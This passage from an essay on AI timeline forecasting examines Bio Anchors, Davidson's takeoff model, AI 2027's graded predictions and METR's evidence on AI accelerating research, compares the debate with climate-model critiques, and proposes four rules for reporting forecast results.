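The retrospective also cites John Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, which adds AI's help with research to Cotra's framework. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, faster growth in effective compute (about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold) and one other change moved the model's date for full automation to around 2030. The rerun also used estimates of how much research AI could already automate, so faster compute growth may not explain the whole shift.

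We cannot yet tell whether Bio Anchors was right apart from one number, because nobody has built the AI system whose arrival it forecast. In the retrospective, 2030 counts as a good answer because it matches what forecasters now expect. At 10.7-fold a year, developers have covered about six and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude since 2020. If AI fully automates AI research in 2027, Cotra's requirement was probably also several orders of magnitude too high, and the corrected model's forecast would be too late.

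### Whether better research would have caught the error

Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models and found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to 2.5 years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities a transformative system would need. She added that others might reasonably shorten it instead.

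Using the 16 months unchanged would have brought the date in the table forward by less than four years, to 2038. Most of the error came from applying a rate for image recognition to frontier AI. There was already some evidence against doing so, because Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some transformers and game-playing systems, as a comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out.

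So this input belonged to the first evidence class and had a lot of influence. A few more retraining experiments in 2020 could have shown that 30 per cent was near the bottom of the plausible range, though they probably would not have produced a precise estimate, since published rates still range from twofold to 50-fold a year. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices as single values, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

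Cotra estimated that 2020's algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate of progress, algorithms improve 256-fold, or by 2.4 orders of magnitude, in twenty years. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence of how efficient algorithms were in 2020.

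In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in the field, not better measurements of algorithmic progress. The first reason changes the event being forecast rather than the estimate of when a given event will happen. Another correction pointed to a later date. Her original report had assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much training data, but a 2022 study found that it needs ten times as much.

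### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, made predictions specific enough to grade within a year. The AI Futures Project graded them itself in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of those were about computing power, which the forecasters thought would get too much weight in that average.

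Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 also held up, such as the prediction that AI agents would be useful but unreliable. An exception was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was at most two months instead of the predicted three to nine. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of what was predicted but listed larger misses for the middle of that year. China had not merged its AI projects, the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI.

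The evidence from Anthropic then changed the assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months before it reached that level in the *AI 2027* scenario. Later in November, Ramez Naam (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those at which AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

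Both assessments can be right because they measure different things. The scenario's task lengths came from tests with clear scoring, so performance on messy office work is a poor check on whether that trend continued. But it is a good check on how soon AI can replace researchers, which the trend was meant to predict.

The forecasters' own dates have moved a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives these medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything:

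| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such AI would arrive before 2028. Over 19 months, Lifland's median had therefore moved four years later and then about seven years earlier. They made the November revision in response to new evidence, but a government that had planned around the medians of April 2025 or January 2026 would have had to start planning again within a year.

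Several newspapers made the first revision look larger than it was by comparing two different kinds of figure. The earlier figure, 2027, was the forecasters' most likely single year. The later one was the new model's output with every input at its median, which can also differ from the median date. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median.

### What a successful forecast confirms

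A correct forecast supports the inputs that affected it. If *AI 2027* gets the growth of training compute right for 2026, that is evidence about investment and chip supply, but little evidence about how good superhuman research taste would be, because that input has not yet affected anything. Grading the scenario by its overall pace hides this difference. Stretching the whole scenario in proportion to the pace so far to get a date for superintelligence assumes that a takeoff depends on the same things as progress in 2025.

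Competing models often make similar predictions about the near future, so a correct prediction may not favour any of them. For example, if labour and computing power have equal weight, models with elasticities of substitution of 0.83 and 1 predict gains too similar to tell apart when labour increases tenfold. When labour increases 100,000-fold, they predict 20-fold and 316-fold gains, respectively.

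Davidson sorts the evidence from METR's report by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the report is strong evidence about the first stage, since labour rose much more than he would have expected from the gain in capability. The second stage is harder to assess. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which refutes only the most extreme form of compute bottleneck, where extra labour is useless. In the versions Davidson finds more plausible, scarce chips cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, so a doubling is too small to test them.

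He also found evidence about the third stage, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate for this stage more, unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up.

None of these stages covers what happens after AI can do all AI research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that Lifland and colleagues treat the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field, as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a slow transition usually think the obstacle is something other than AI research, such as collecting data about other kinds of work. Tadepalli is right that faster progress at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds, and slow progress wouldn't have given them one either.

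A failed forecast can be more informative than a successful one, but it doesn't always show which input was wrong. In August, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' distributions put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 per cent. If METR's estimate is roughly right, something in the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues listed several possible errors but could not settle on one.

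### Whether a weak model is worse than none

Critics think such models do harm because people believe them. titotal ended a critique of *AI 2027* by warning that people were basing life decisions on a shoddy toy model, and advised them to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier complained about Bio Anchors that an apparently complicated model could depend on one or two inputs, and that many of its values were vague guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress, but he mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

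Defenders reply that people who reject a model still act on some view of the future, usually one they haven't written down. A student who ignores *AI 2027* and spends ten years preparing for a career in AI policy is assuming a slow takeoff. Some choices also can't be made to suit every timeline. Preparing for a takeoff in three years means joining a government office now, while preparing for one in thirty may mean getting a doctorate first. Astral Codex Ten adds that uncertainty about a forecast isn't reassuring, since the outcome could as easily be worse than the forecast as better.

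Bio Anchors gives some support both for building explicit models and for distrusting their output. Because its inputs were explicit, Nostalgebraist could find a weak one, and others could replace it when better data arrived. A bare opinion that AI would arrive around 2050 would have had no inputs to check or replace. But the model's output could still mislead. Believing it helped readers who thought transformative AI was centuries away, but would have hurt a reader who had admitted to having no idea and had therefore kept a one in four chance for 2030.

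Whether a poor model is worse than none therefore depends on what it replaces and who reads it. Publishing one is nearly always useful to people who will examine the inputs, but for people who will see only the predicted date, a narrow distribution built on guesses is worse than a plain statement that nobody knows.

### The same dispute about climate models

Economists have argued for longer about how much confidence a model's output deserves. GATE's full title calls it an integrated assessment model, a name for models that combine the climate and the economy to estimate the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called such models "close to useless" for analysing policy. One of his objections was that modellers have wide freedom to choose the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is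 worth $226 today at a rate of 1.5 per cent and $12 at 4.5 per cent.

Pindyck also objected that the equations for climate damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were no use for assessing the most important outcome, a catastrophe. Martin Weitzman had shown in 2012 how much the first problem could affect estimates by comparing two damage equations. Both put the loss from 2°C of warming at about 1 per cent of output. At 6°C, one gave a loss of 8 per cent and the other 50 per cent.

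Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied in 2017 that American regulators have to weigh costs against benefits, and that a regulator without an estimate of climate damage in effect treats that damage as zero. They wanted better models rather than none. John Weyant argued that the models are more useful for understanding how the parts interact than for producing exact numbers. Pindyck himself proposed asking experts how likely very bad outcomes are. That avoids false precision in the equations, but the experts' reasoning is harder to inspect than a damage equation.

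The criticism applies more strongly to GATE. Since 2013, climate economists have replaced some of the invented damage equations with estimates from data on harvests, deaths and energy use, which they can compare between hot and cool places. AI doesn't yet do all the work anywhere, so nobody can estimate GATE's training requirement or its ceiling on software in the same way. The regulators' defence is also weaker here, because few decisions about AI need a single takeoff date. Weyant's defence applies best, because researchers can use GATE to study how investment responds if AI automates more tasks, provided nobody treats the year the model gives for that automation as a finding.

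### Four rules for reporting a result

A report should show how much of its answer comes from measurement and how much from judgement. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates that AI's contribution to coding speed doubles every five months. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months, so the gain doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually capable model, and he chose five partly out of deference to colleagues. With his other inputs, the wait for an Automated Coder is 8 months at the surveyed rate, 15 months with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and 21 months with a doubling time of five. Both changes are reasonable, but readers should know that judgement more than doubled the wait.

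When nobody can estimate an input, the result should be stated as conditional on it. Lifland and colleagues' 35 to 65 per cent chance of expert-level AI in every field before 2028 depends on the step that Tadepalli disputes, from a superhuman AI researcher to expert-level AI in every field. Suppose, for illustration, that a superhuman AI researcher has a 70 per cent chance of arriving early enough in 2027. The total is then 56 per cent if the remaining step has an 80 per cent chance of finishing by the end of the year, but 7 per cent if that chance is only 10 per cent. Giving both results would show readers what the disagreement is about. Cotra (2026) states such a condition in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where superintelligence within a year follows only "if acceleration compounds".

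Forecasters should also publish what other model structures give. Lifland and colleagues did this well for their claim that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research gain per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
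| Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of labour gains | Mid-2028 |

The spread between the methods is more than a year. That is useful to know, but the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company and could all be wrong together. Agreement between methods deserves the same caution. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of dating the Automated Coder gave him nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and within three months his group's forecasts had moved substantially. The group tried not to look at results while choosing values, and disclosed that Lifland had seen the output of a simple version first. More modellers should disclose whether they saw results before choosing their values.

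Lastly, a forecaster should name an observation that would change the answer. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI rather than to training compute. Tadepalli points out that METR didn't rule out another cause, growth in computing power for experiments, which a company would have reason to expand as its researchers became more productive. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, which is nearly a third of the way to a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

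Another reason for doubt comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the newest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3-fold, whereas Anthropic's informal staff polls had reached 12-fold. Knowing how much Anthropic's experiment compute has grown since October 2025 would help considerably to determine how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic has that number, but METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the public report.
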